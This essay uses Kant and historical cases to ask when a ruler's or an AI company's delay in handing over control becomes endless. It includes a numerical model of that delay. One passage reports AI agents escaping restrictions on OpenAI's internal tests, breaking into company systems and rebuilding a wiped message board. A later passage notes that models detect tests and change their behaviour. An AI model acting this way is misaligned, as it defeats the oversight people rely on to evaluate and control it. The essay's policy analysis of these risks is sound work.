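Weinrib (2019), in *The Principles of Constitutional Reform*, complains that leading political and constitutional theories are indifferent to whether liberal democratic constitutions emerge and survive. He draws on Kant to argue that bringing them about is a public duty. If so, reform is part of the job of governing, and critics can say that a ruler who stalls is failing in his office, a stronger complaint than saying he lacks virtue. But they would still need a way to show that he is late, and someone to act on it.

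### Absolutism as a stage

Taylor thinks Kant had more to rely on than the ruler's conscience. In the essay on enlightenment, Kant compared limits on civil freedom to a hard shell around a seed. Taylor takes the shell to be an enlightened absolute monarchy with a strong army, which keeps order while people learn to think for themselves. A half-enlightened republic might not give them that chance, because its citizens would censor ideas that offended them. The growing seed breaks the shell when people used to questioning everything start to question the monarch's right to rule.

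A selfish king might allow this because he has rivals, and religious toleration and education make his country richer and more inventive, and therefore stronger. Later he runs short of money and has to ask his subjects' representatives for it. Kant's example was Louis XVI, who summoned the Estates General, the French representative assembly, in 1789 because of the state's debts. In Kant's account, sovereignty then passed to the people, and a republic, once established, does not have to give it back. Each step suits the king at the time, but together they end absolute rule.

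Some monarchies did decline in roughly this way, but this is a weak check on an attentive ruler. Taylor admits that the political reforms are hard to reconcile with an absolute monarch's interests, and that the whole process depends on short-sightedness. Kant called Louis's decision a very serious error of judgement, and later kings could learn from it. Foreign rivalry can also delay reform, since Kant let a state keep a despotic constitution while its neighbours were dangerous.

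The process also requires a ruler who needs his subjects' money and talents. A ruler who could get both elsewhere would feel much less pressure to share power. A government or company whose AI did most of the work might be in that position.

### Rehberg's challenge

August Wilhelm Rehberg, a conservative critic of the French Revolution who knew Kant's philosophy well, doubted that a monarch should plan the transition at all. As Gregory explains, Rehberg accepted that morality has a rational foundation but thought that pure principles rule out only extremes, such as one person's complete submission to another's will, and that the rest must depend on history and culture. He thought law should grow out of a people's traditions and agreements, and he wanted the estates, which represented the established orders of society, to be able to ratify or veto the central government's proposals.

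If Rehberg is right, reason does not specify one constitution that every ruler must work toward, so it is unclear which reforms a ruler could be late in making. This view has a serious drawback. Writing in 1828 about the West Indies, Rehberg seems to have regarded slavery as permissible if the law placed some limits on owners' power. By that standard, very few regimes would ever be overdue for reform.

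Kant declined to answer Rehberg publicly. He told his editor that a reply would take too long, be dangerous and achieve nothing. Gregory argues that Kant nevertheless moved some way towards Rehberg's position. Kant had earlier held that a law is just if the people could have consented to it. From 1795 he also required their actual consent, given through representatives. He later wrote that a sovereign who changed the constitution alone might wrong a people who abhorred the new one. Gregory acknowledges that Taylor and others don't think Kant changed his mind.

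On Gregory's reading, the ruler is no longer the sole judge of timing, because the people have to accept the change. That is an improvement, but it also gives him a new reason to wait, since he can say that his subjects don't want reform yet. Without a representative body, nobody can check whether that is true. Rehberg's estates could at least have given an answer, but Rehberg would have reserved political rights for the noble, educated and propertied, who had their own reasons to refuse reform.

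### When a regime is no longer a state

In *Kant, the State, and Revolution*, Maliks (2013) asks when a ruler loses his authority altogether. He accepts that nobody may resist a state, but argues that a very tyrannical regime is not a state and that people must not obey it. They are responsible for judging whether their regime has reached that point, which requires them to evaluate the regime as a whole but not the morality of every law.

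Ripstein draws a similar line between despotism and barbarism. A despotic state may be unjust and oppressive, but it still provides some security for people and their property. Barbarism is rule by force without law, and nobody owes it obedience. Crooked Timber's *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism* (2010), which calls Kant's views on resistance "frankly embarrassing", explains that this distinction lets Ripstein avoid saying it was wrong to fight the Nazis.

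Both proposals make Kant's position easier to accept, but under both, private people must sometimes judge their rulers. If they can tell whether they live in a state, it isn't obvious why they can't tell that forty years is too long to wait for an elected assembly. A Kantian might answer that extreme tyranny is easier to recognise and less open to dispute. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address the ruler who merely stalls. His rule is clearly not barbarism, since he keeps the courts open and protects property, but he never shares power.

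Kant's view of France was less rigid than his ban on resistance suggests. Maliks (2023), in *Kant y la Revolución Francesa*, argues that Kant distinguished legitimate political transition from lawless popular rebellion. Summoning the Estates General presumably counts as transition, since the king gave the power away. Kant also held that if an illegal revolution produces a better constitution, nobody may force the people back under the old one, and that rulers should treat revolutions as a call for fundamental reform. A revolution could therefore end a ruler's permission to delay reform, even against his will, but Kant forbade subjects to start one.

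## How a permission to wait becomes endless

In a 1793 footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, Kant attacked a common excuse for delay, the claim that others are "not yet ripe" for freedom. He complained that even quite able people said this about a nation struggling for legal freedom, about a landowner's serfs, and about humanity in general when the subject was freedom of belief. Kant replied that on this assumption freedom will never arrive, because nobody can ripen for freedom without already being free.

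His argument is that people learn to reason well only through their own efforts, which they can make only if they are free. He conceded that their first attempts would be crude and would usually leave them in more pain and danger than when someone else gave them orders and looked after them. He thought they had to put up with this because there was no other way to mature.

Two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant used the same word himself when he let an unjust constitution stand until everything was ripe for a complete change. The two passages are consistent if Kant meant here that a ruler may wait for a safer moment, and meant earlier that he may not wait for his subjects to become people who deserve freedom.

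### Circumstances and fitness

Kant draws roughly this line in the footnote. He did not object to rulers who postpone freedom because the circumstances of the time force them to, even "very far into the future". He objected to rulers who make it a principle that their subjects are unfit for freedom and that they may therefore withhold it indefinitely. In his view, such rulers usurp the authority of God, who created people for freedom. He admitted that the principle makes it easier to rule a state, a household or a church, but asked whether it also makes ruling more just.

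The distinction is useful, but a determined ruler can evade it by describing his people's unfitness as a circumstance. He may sincerely deny that they are incapable by nature and point out that few of them can read at present. It seems sensible to judge him by whether he is building schools. If he has built none in twenty years, he is treating illiteracy as permanent, even if he calls it a circumstance.

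Kant's claim about learning is also too strong. People can learn a good deal about government before they have any share in it, by reading, arguing and watching others govern. But to learn how to make decisions that bind other people and then live with the results, they need some authority, though not all of it at once. On this argument, a ruler may hand over power in stages but may not withhold all of it.

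### Macaulay, Cornford and King

The British historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay made a similar point in an 1825 essay on the poet John Milton. Many politicians of his day thought it self-evident that no people ought to be free until they were fit to use their freedom. Macaulay compared these politicians to the fool in an old story who would not go into the water until he had learnt to swim. He wrote that people who must become wise and good in slavery before they are freed "may indeed wait forever".

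Macaulay didn't deny the crimes of the English Parliament's side in the civil war, but he defended it against writers who dwelt on them. He compared a newly freed people to northern soldiers camped in wine country, who get drunk at first but after a few months are more temperate than they ever were at home. He blamed the excesses on the old government, which had banned free discussion and kept people ignorant of their rights and duties. If he was right, early failures are better evidence about the previous regime than about what the people can do.

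He then took the argument too far. He held that the more violent the outrages, the surer we can be that the revolution was necessary, and on that view no result could count against a reform. People who learn to swim in deep water sometimes drown. A cautious reformer could start with changes that would do less harm if they failed, as a learner starts in shallow water, without putting off reform altogether.

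*Microcosmographia Academica* (Cornford, 1908), a Cambridge classicist's satirical guide for young academics who want to change their university, turns the excuse into a mock rule. Its "Principle of Unripe Time" holds that people should not do now what they now think right, because the moment at which they think it right has not yet arrived. This is absurd because someone who judges that an action is right at present has already taken the timing into account. Cornford also compared time to the medlar, a fruit with "a trick of going rotten before it is ripe". A chance for reform can likewise pass while people wait for a better one.

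Cornford thought real dishonesty was rare and that most obstruction came from honest fear, so reform can fail even when nobody is a villain. His academics refuse to act justly because others may then expect more justice than they have the courage to provide. They ask for a fair trial for the present system but never offer the alternative one.

In his *Letter from Birmingham City Jail* (1963), the American civil rights leader Martin Luther King answered clergymen who considered his protests against segregation untimely. He wrote that he had yet to join a campaign that was "well timed" in the view of people who had not suffered unduly from segregation. For years he had heard the word "Wait!", and it had "almost always meant 'Never.'" While Kant argued that "not yet" implies never, King reported from experience that it usually turned out that way, and he cited more than 340 years of waiting.

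King also thought that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily. An individual may see that he is wrong and give way, but groups, he wrote, citing the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, tend to be more immoral than individuals. This is a problem for Kant, who relied on the conscience of a single ruler, and a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the conscience of a company or a government department.

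### Kant and Atlantic slavery

Kant had used the excuse himself. In notes from the 1780s, which Kleingeld (2024) quotes in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, he wrote that Native Americans and Black people could not govern themselves and therefore served only as slaves. In a 1788 essay, as Lu-Adler (2022) points out in *Kant and Slavery*, he cited with approval the merchant James Tobin, who opposed abolition and claimed that freed slaves all became tramps. In 1792, the year before the footnote, he told students that something essential in the character of Black people made them unable to use freedom well. These statements plainly make unfitness for freedom a principle. Kant's argument against that principle, that God created human beings for freedom, applies to enslaved Africans, but his examples do not mention them.

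Scholars disagree about whether Kant later changed his mind. Lu-Adler (2024), in *Slavery and Kant's Doctrine of Right*, argues that he never called for the abolition of Atlantic slavery, although he had several opportunities and knew that campaigners in Britain were attacking the slave trade. She attributes this partly to his theory, which treated right as a relation between people who already belong to a state and have legal standing in it. European law counted enslaved Africans as property, so their claims fell outside the theory. By contrast, the French writer Louis de Jaucourt argued in 1765 that people carry their right to freedom everywhere, that it overrides any law permitting slavery, and that it would be better to destroy the colonies than to maintain them that way. Lu-Adler speculates that Kant may have found abolition too destabilising for the European states.

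Kleingeld replies that Kant changed his position. From 1795 he condemned the "horrifying" injustice of European powers on other continents, accused them of counting the inhabitants as nothing, and described slavery on the Caribbean sugar islands as exceptionally cruel. He also stopped ranking races by their ability to govern themselves and looked forward to a lawful community of all peoples. Kleingeld admits that Kant never explicitly withdrew the ranking, but thinks he can't have kept it, because he had used it to justify the colonial rule he now condemned.

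One disagreement between Lu-Adler and Kleingeld is about delay. In 1798 Kant mentioned British debates on the slave trade as an example of how a minister could stage opposition in Parliament to make Parliament look independent. Lu-Adler takes the remark as a sign that Kant had no interest in the trade itself. Kleingeld thinks Kant most likely meant Henry Dundas, a minister who managed to delay abolition in the mid-1790s. If so, Kant was objecting to a stalling tactic. That is possible, but a remark in brackets is weak evidence for it.

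Kleingeld seems right that in the 1795 text Kant condemns what Europeans did to their victims and isn't only worried about the effects on Europe. But condemning an injustice doesn't settle when it must end. Kleingeld concedes that Kant did not discuss the process of abolition, and on either reading he never told any government when it had to free anyone.

If Lu-Adler is right about the theory, the case also shows that the people least able to complain are likely to wait longest. Kant's subjects could at least complain in print, as members of the state, that a reform was late, but enslaved people had no recognised standing to do so. Many people affected by advanced AI live outside the countries whose laws could bind the steward. They are in a weaker position than citizens of those countries, though nothing like that of the enslaved.

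### Cugoano's seven years

Quobna Ottobah Cugoano proposed a transition out of slavery that had an end. Kidnappers took him at thirteen from his home in what is now Ghana, and he was a slave in Grenada before he reached England and regained his freedom. In 1787 he published *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil of Slavery*, which demanded that Britain abolish slavery immediately. But he thought some people should keep working for their former owners for a time, a condition he called "lawful servitude".

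Olsthoorn (2024) reconstructs the plan in *After Abolition*. Nobody would serve more than seven years in total, including years already spent in slavery. Someone enslaved for five years would serve two more, and someone enslaved for eight would go free at once. Meanwhile, owners would have to pay reasonable wages, provide instruction and stop all violence, and nobody could buy or sell people. An owner who failed to maintain and instruct his workers would lose them to someone who would do so.

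Cugoano justified postponing freedom as a way to repay a debt. He thought the work would cover the purchase price and the cost of education, and he modelled the arrangement on a law in the Book of Exodus that frees a Hebrew servant in the seventh year. As Olsthoorn notes, he did not argue that Black people weren't ready for freedom, though even some abolitionists did. James Ramsay, Tobin's opponent in a public controversy, wrote that most enslaved people needed a master to provide for them and that full liberty would be no blessing.

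This is hard to defend as justice. It makes the victims of a crime reimburse the people who paid for it, and Olsthoorn points out that it clashes with Cugoano's own view that enslavers deserved punishment and owed compensation. Some readers think Cugoano asked for what he could realistically get, but Olsthoorn thinks he believed the Bible authorised it.

It has strengths as a design for a transition. An owner can't gain time by stalling, because the years before the reform count too. He also can't keep his workers ignorant and then cite their ignorance as a reason to delay, because he is responsible for teaching them and loses them if he doesn't.

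But Cugoano also required people to behave honestly and make suitable progress in knowledge before they went free, and he didn't say who would judge this or what would happen to those who failed. An owner with influence over that judgement could have kept people well past the seventh year. Britain's scheme of 1834 made most freed people work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices". It was meant to bind fieldworkers until 1840 but ended in 1838.

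### Why the waiting does not end

These cases show four mechanisms that can make a temporary delay permanent. They often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

Kant and Macaulay were concerned with conditions that people can meet only by exercising the power withheld from them. A steward of advanced AI can create such a condition without meaning to. It may say, truthfully, that no public body has the experience to control these systems. But a public body gets that experience mainly by seeing internal test results, making decisions that bind the steward, and learning which were mistakes. If the steward keeps every binding decision for itself, its claim will still be true in ten years.

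The obvious remedy is to hand over some real decisions early, starting with those that people can reverse. A steward may object that a mistake with the most dangerous systems might be irreversible. This is a serious objection, but it also applies to the steward, which has no more practice than anyone else at surviving such a mistake.

A standard can also rise as people approach it. A king asks the province for trained judges. When it has them, he asks for experienced judges, and then for judges whom no party distrusts. He may be sincere, because each improvement makes the next defect easier to see. With AI, the standard can also rise because the models change. Officials who have learnt to examine this year's models may not know how to examine next year's, so they can keep learning every year without catching up.

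Standards sometimes ought to rise, which is why nobody would license surgeons today by the rules of 1850. So a higher standard doesn't prove that the steward is stalling. It is more suspicious if the steward applies the new standard only to its would-be successor and never to itself. Cornford's "fair trial" is one-sided in the same way, because only the existing system ever gets one.

The holder of power may also benefit from delay. Cugoano wrote that enslavers kept Black people as ignorant as they could, so they caused the unreadiness from which they profited. A holder with better intentions also has something to lose, such as income, influence or the pleasure of being the responsible one. These interests can distort his judgement of the risks even if he is honest, and they give him little reason to hurry the preparations. They may also grow over time. A company whose systems become more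 valuable each year will have more to give up next year than it has now, while the people who might press it to do so may have less influence over it.

The remaining mechanism can operate even when the steward acts in good faith and the standard stays fixed. Suppose a steward reasons that a handover this year would be dangerous, while one more year of the present arrangement would do little harm. The steward may well be right. But this reasoning doesn't depend on the year, so if nothing changes, it will be just as good next year and every year after.

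### A numerical illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this works. Suppose that handing over control before anyone has prepared for it would do damage of D = 100, and that each further year of unaccountable control does damage of h = 3. The steward gives damage done next year 0.95 times the weight of the same damage done today. Preparation, such as training officials and testing procedures, reduces D by a share g each year.

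Every year the steward compares two options. If it hands over now, the cost is the current D. If it waits a year and hands over then, the cost is h plus 0.95(1 − g) times the current D. Waiting is therefore the cheaper option as long as

h < (1 − 0.95(1 − g)) × D.

If nobody prepares, g is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Since 3 is less than 5, the steward waits. D is still 100 the next year and every year after, so the steward never hands over. Its calculation is correct, because at this discount rate losses of 3 a year for ever add up to only 60, which is less than 100. The whole case for waiting comes from the discount. A steward that counted later losses in full would save nothing by putting off an unchanged danger and ought to hand over at once.

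Now suppose preparation removes a tenth of the danger each year, so g = 0.1. At first the steward has a stronger reason to wait, because the right-hand side is 14.5. But D shrinks to 90 after one year and 81 after two. After fifteen years it is about 20.6, and another year's delay would save slightly less than 3, so the steward hands over. The total loss, discounted to the present, is about 42.

The steward may not feel all the harm done by its unaccountable control, since most of that harm falls on other people. If it feels only h = 1, it waits until year 26, counting today as year 0. The table gives the year of handover for other rates of preparation.

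| Danger removed each year (g) | Handover if the steward counts h = 3 | Handover if it feels only h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 2% | year 42 | year 96 |
| 5% | year 23 | year 45 |
| 10% | year 15 | year 26 |
| 20% | year 10 | year 15 |

The other mechanisms fit into the same calculation. If the people who are to take over can learn only by exercising authority, and the steward gives them none, g is 0 however many reports the steward commissions. If the steward prepares at g = 0.1 but also raises its estimate of the remaining danger by a ninth each year, the two effects cancel out, so D stays at 100 and the steward never hands over authority.

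In these examples, the duty to prepare makes the permission to wait finite. Kant's demand that a ruler constantly pursue a better constitution, which can look like a pious addition to the permission, makes the difference between waiting fifteen years and waiting for ever. The duty isn't quite enough by itself, though. A steward that sees no harm at all in holding on will wait for ever however well it prepares. So will one whose preparations stall while the danger is still above 60, because at that level another year's delay still saves more than 3.

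Preparation also has to be carried out, because promising it without doing it can cause harm. Suppose the yearly damage is 6. A steward that isn't preparing should then hand over immediately, since 6 is more than 5. If it could remove a tenth of the danger each year, it would be justified in waiting nine years. A steward that announces such a programme every January but never carries it out can therefore give a good reason each year for waiting, even though it should have handed over at the start.

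The calculation treats the handover as a single event, although a steward could share some decisions now and others later, and learn from the results. It keeps h fixed, but unaccountable control may do more damage as AI becomes more powerful, and D may grow for the same reason. It also adds together harms that fall on different people. A Kantian would object to treating people's claim to a share in making the law as a harm of 3 that someone else may weigh against the risk of disorder.

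It also assumes the numbers are known, when in practice the steward would estimate them. With no preparation, a steward that estimates the yearly damage at 4 will never hand over, while one that estimates it at 6 should hand over today. Outsiders would find it hard to show which estimate was right, and the steward has an interest in the lower one.

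## The reasons AI stewards give for waiting

A steward that wants more time has to explain why a handover now would do more harm than another year of its own control. AI companies mainly argue that the technology is too dangerous to share and that rivals would replace any company that slowed down or gave up control. They mostly use both arguments to explain how fast they build and release models, so it is not immediately clear how far either one supports keeping control.

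### The danger of letting go

Some transfers are irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies or fix faults in them that it discovers later. Theft is just as irreversible, and every additional institution that holds the weights is another place to steal them from. Anthropic (2026) cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found it "currently not possible" to secure weights against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking agencies.

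The companies also have trouble controlling the systems they already hold. Between May and July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got past the restrictions on OpenAI's internal tests and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days. A newly created public agency would probably have been slower to notice. But the incident also counts against the present holders, who knew the systems best and still took about two months to understand what was happening.

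Handing control of the strongest AI to one government could make matters worse. A government already commands police, courts and an army, but it needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. With the strongest AI, it might need them much less. Amodei has written that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk, because they control the data centres, know best how to use the models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Anyone who shares these fears has a reason to oppose a transfer to a single ministry and an equally good reason to want someone outside the company who can overrule it.

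Most of these dangers depend on who holds the weights. A regulator that can stop a release needs the test results and staff who understand them, but not a copy of the model. So safety is a strong argument against publishing the weights and a fairly strong one against moving them to an untried body, but a much weaker one against letting an outside body block a release.

### The cost of yielding alone

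Anthropic made the argument from competition in February 2026, when it rewrote its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a scenario in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on without them. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

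Race pressure can keep companies from slowing down even when all of them would rather slow down together than race each other. Suppose each of two companies most wants to race while the other slows. Its second choice is that both slow, its third is that both race, and its last is to slow alone. If the other company slows, a company that races gets its first choice instead of its second. If the other races, it gets its third choice instead of its last. Both therefore race and get their third choice, although slowing together would have given both their second.

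Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the real situation in much the same way, saying that each company can slow itself but not the others, and that the same is true of countries. They add that investors have bet on speed. By one estimate they cite, Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

The argument depends on the claim that the company's place is worth keeping. Each company may sincerely believe that the world is safer if it leads, but they can't all be right. The same problem arises between countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Until someone answers those questions, nobody can tell when a lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

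The ranking also suggests a way out. A company loses nothing by promising to slow down if its rivals do, provided it can check whether they have. So race pressure may excuse a company for not slowing down alone, but it doesn't excuse refusing to make a conditional promise or opposing a law that would bind everyone equally.

### What the companies said and did in 2026

Anthropic's old policy included what most readers took to be a promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. The February version dropped it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the promise had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protections. The company kept its existing protections. It also committed to publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and,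 every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, government had moved slowly, and one company could not achieve the strongest protections by itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to judge badly once he heard the Sirens, and a company that expects commercial temptation might want to bind itself for the same reason.

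In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the OpenAI incident had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
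2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that the plan would give evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. Altman agreed with Amodei and made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right even if the details still needed work.

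These replies weaken the argument from competition a little. In February Anthropic could say it did not know whether its rivals would ever slow down, but by mid-September the heads of three of them had said they agreed. Still, agreeing is easy, and Musk's three-word reply did not commit him to anything.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Nate Soares, who wants the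 development of superintelligent AI stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to speed up. They could agree that Anthropic should not amass power, but the statement does not say who should hold it instead.

Six days later Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping models internal would also take the company further from a handover. The public would be safer from misuse of the model, but a few thousand employees could use a system that nobody else had, and outsiders would know less about it than about a product they can buy.

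On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on the most advanced AI, including audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will on its own wait 14 days before it lets a new model help build the next one, and it has put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and the 14 days Anthropic will wait by itself is a rough measure of race pressure.

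### Whether the time goes into a handover

Kant allowed a delay only if it served the reform. In September Amodei argued that an extra year or two would let researchers make progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He added that society must have a say in how people use AI and would gain time to deliberate. These are good reasons to slow development, which would also give officials fewer new models to catch up with. But if nobody uses the time to build a public body that could take over some decisions, the delay will end with safer models but the same people in charge.

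Anthropic has begun some preparatory work with embedded evaluators, who will learn how the company makes decisions. A regulator could later use that knowledge. In the earlier calculation, the evaluators raise g, the share of the danger that preparation removes each year.

Embedded evaluators do not share control, however. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related point, that an outsider at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. METR, an evaluation group, was in that position when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October. By this standard, embedded evaluators are a useful step toward a handover, but their presence does not transfer any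 control.

The legislative proposals would go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite. Williams and Freund had complained in March that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own reasoning implied, and the November proposals partly answer them. Supporting a bill that bound Anthropic in a way it disliked would be even better evidence that it wants more than to protect itself.

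Meanwhile the company has acquired new reasons to keep control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares. The sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. People who buy shares at that price are counting on future profits, and many will resist any transfer of control that threatens those profits. So even if Amodei is sincere, a handover in 2028 will probably meet more opposition inside the company than one in 2025 would have.

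### Whether the steward helps to cause the race

Each of Kant's despots could put off reform by pointing at the others. AI companies can do the same, and Amodei comes close to admitting it. He wrote in November that a safety-minded company does more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes more harshly that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, even the best of which he considers woefully inadequate.

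A steward that helps create race pressure can't treat it as wholly outside its control. But Anthropic is only one of several causes. If it closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would carry on, perhaps a little more slowly. It seems that the pressure still gives Anthropic some excuse, but that Anthropic also has a duty to reduce its share of the pressure where the sacrifice would be tolerable.

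A company that slows down may lose less than the argument from competition suggests. In a footnote, Amodei says that his strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall to second place and keep most of its influence on safety. The February policy describes a much worse outcome, in which a company that slows down can no longer do safety research at all. A long pause could lead to that, but it is hard to see how a two-month delay or letting a regulator veto a release would.

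Competition between countries is harder to deal with, because no common government can bind them. But countries can sometimes stop without trusting each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Inspecting AI may be harder than counting missiles because software is easy to hide, but it is difficult to hide the data centres used to train the largest models.

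### New models as new acquisitions

Kant's permission does not cover new acquisitions, and Anthropic has kept training more capable models since Amodei began saying he was uncomfortable with the power of companies like his own. In September he said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

A model that can do things no earlier one could, such as run a research programme or break into other people's computers, gives whoever controls it power that nobody had the year before. A defender could say that a new model is like new equipment for an old garrison, since the king still holds the same province. That comparison is reasonable for a model that only does the same work faster or more cheaply.

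The defender might then argue that somebody worse would otherwise acquire the power first. Kant's political moralist excused conquest in much the same way. Such a claim is sometimes true, and it may then justify the act as self-defence. But that would be a separate justification, which the company would have to establish for each model, and the permission to delay adds nothing to it.

So the permission doesn't seem to cover more capable models. A steward could respect this limit by keeping its existing models for now and letting an outside body decide, from the start of training, whether and how it may use each model that goes well beyond them. This gradual handover would avoid the objection that a sudden transfer might break something that works. A serious drawback is that the outside body would have to deal with the most dangerous models first.

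### Whether the permission reaches a company at all

Kant accepted that unjust constitutions could stand for a time because he thought a bad legal order was better than none. Anthropic can't use this reason, Kant's main one for patience, because a company is not a legal order. If it lost control of its models tomorrow, courts and police would still function, and the alternative to its control is government under existing law. A government that holds advanced AI can use Kant's reason more plausibly, at least where a change would put the state itself at risk.

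The company can still use the reason Kant gave for waiting in the case of the annexed province, that a hasty transfer might defeat its own purpose. But it would have to show that a particular transfer to a particular body carries this risk, and general remarks about chaos would not be enough.

Defenders of the companies have two good replies. The first is that existing law may not cover the problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls the voluntary commitments of AI companies the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. If so, removing the companies' control before a legislature acts could leave nobody in charge of the most dangerous part of the technology.

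But Rost's other cases suggest that the gap is not permanent. The American regulator of medical devices can recall a device that uses AI or withdraw permission to sell it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending but forbade them to treat its score as decisive. Those systems are much simpler than advanced AI, but public bodies could restrain them because they had been given the authority to do so. Anthropic itself notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could also sign a contract that let an outside body halt a release, without waiting for legislation. Rosenbacke and colleagues place this step between publishing information and passing a law.

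The second reply is that there may not yet be anyone fit to take over oversight. Rost argues that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system. Recent models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and he thinks that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem. This is a strong reason to doubt that a public agency could oversee such a model today, and nearly as strong a reason to doubt that the company can.

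The choice therefore depends on who would do the job less badly. The company has more expertise, and a public body has less to gain from a favourable answer. A company that sincerely thinks no recipient is fit has an obvious remedy. It could lend the public body its experts, or pay for the body to train its own, which would narrow the gap in expertise while preserving the difference in interests.

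### One project or several

Some people would address both reasons at once by merging the leading companies into a single project under one government. Such a project could slow down without losing ground to a domestic rival. It would have fewer copies of the weights to guard and would get help from security agencies, which RAND expects will be needed for the highest level of protection. A legislature could question one set of managers instead of five or six who blame one another.

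The case against a state project is at least as strong. While there are several companies, outsiders can compare them, and an alarmed employee can leave for another or speak from experience of both. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". A secret state project could make speaking out like this a crime. It would also combine the power of AI with that of the police, which is the concentration that the safety argument warns against, and it might frighten other countries into racing harder.

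Unlike a company, a government can say that the legal order would collapse without it. It can add that foreign enemies make this a bad moment to share power. Kant accepted both as reasons for delay. Centralising AI under a government would therefore move control to a steward with better excuses for waiting than companies have now. It would be a handover only if legislators and courts could overrule the project in practice, and even then people in other countries would have no say.

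Several developers under one regulator that could stop any of them would secure much of the benefit with less of the risk. Anthropic's policy recommends something similar, in which third parties decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. Neither this arrangement nor a single American project would solve the problem of competition with China.

### Reasons that can expire

Kant's subjects could usefully ask a ruler whether his reason for waiting could ever stop being true. The same question also separates the companies' reasons fairly well.

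| Reason for waiting | What would end it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can protect the weights from the most capable states | Security that meets a published standard | Outside security experts |
| Rivals would overtake a company that yielded alone | A law or a verified agreement that binds the rivals | Anyone |
| The company has no significant lead to spend | A significant lead | The company, by its own estimate |
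| China must not get ahead | No margin or period specified | Nobody |
| Public institutions are too slow or lack expertise | No standard specified | Nobody |

The last two may be true, but nobody can meet them as conditions for readiness, because nobody knows what would count as meeting them. A steward could easily improve them by saying how many trained examiners a public agency would need, or which decisions the steward would share once the agency had correctly assessed three models in a row. The steward might set the standard too high, but people could then argue about it.

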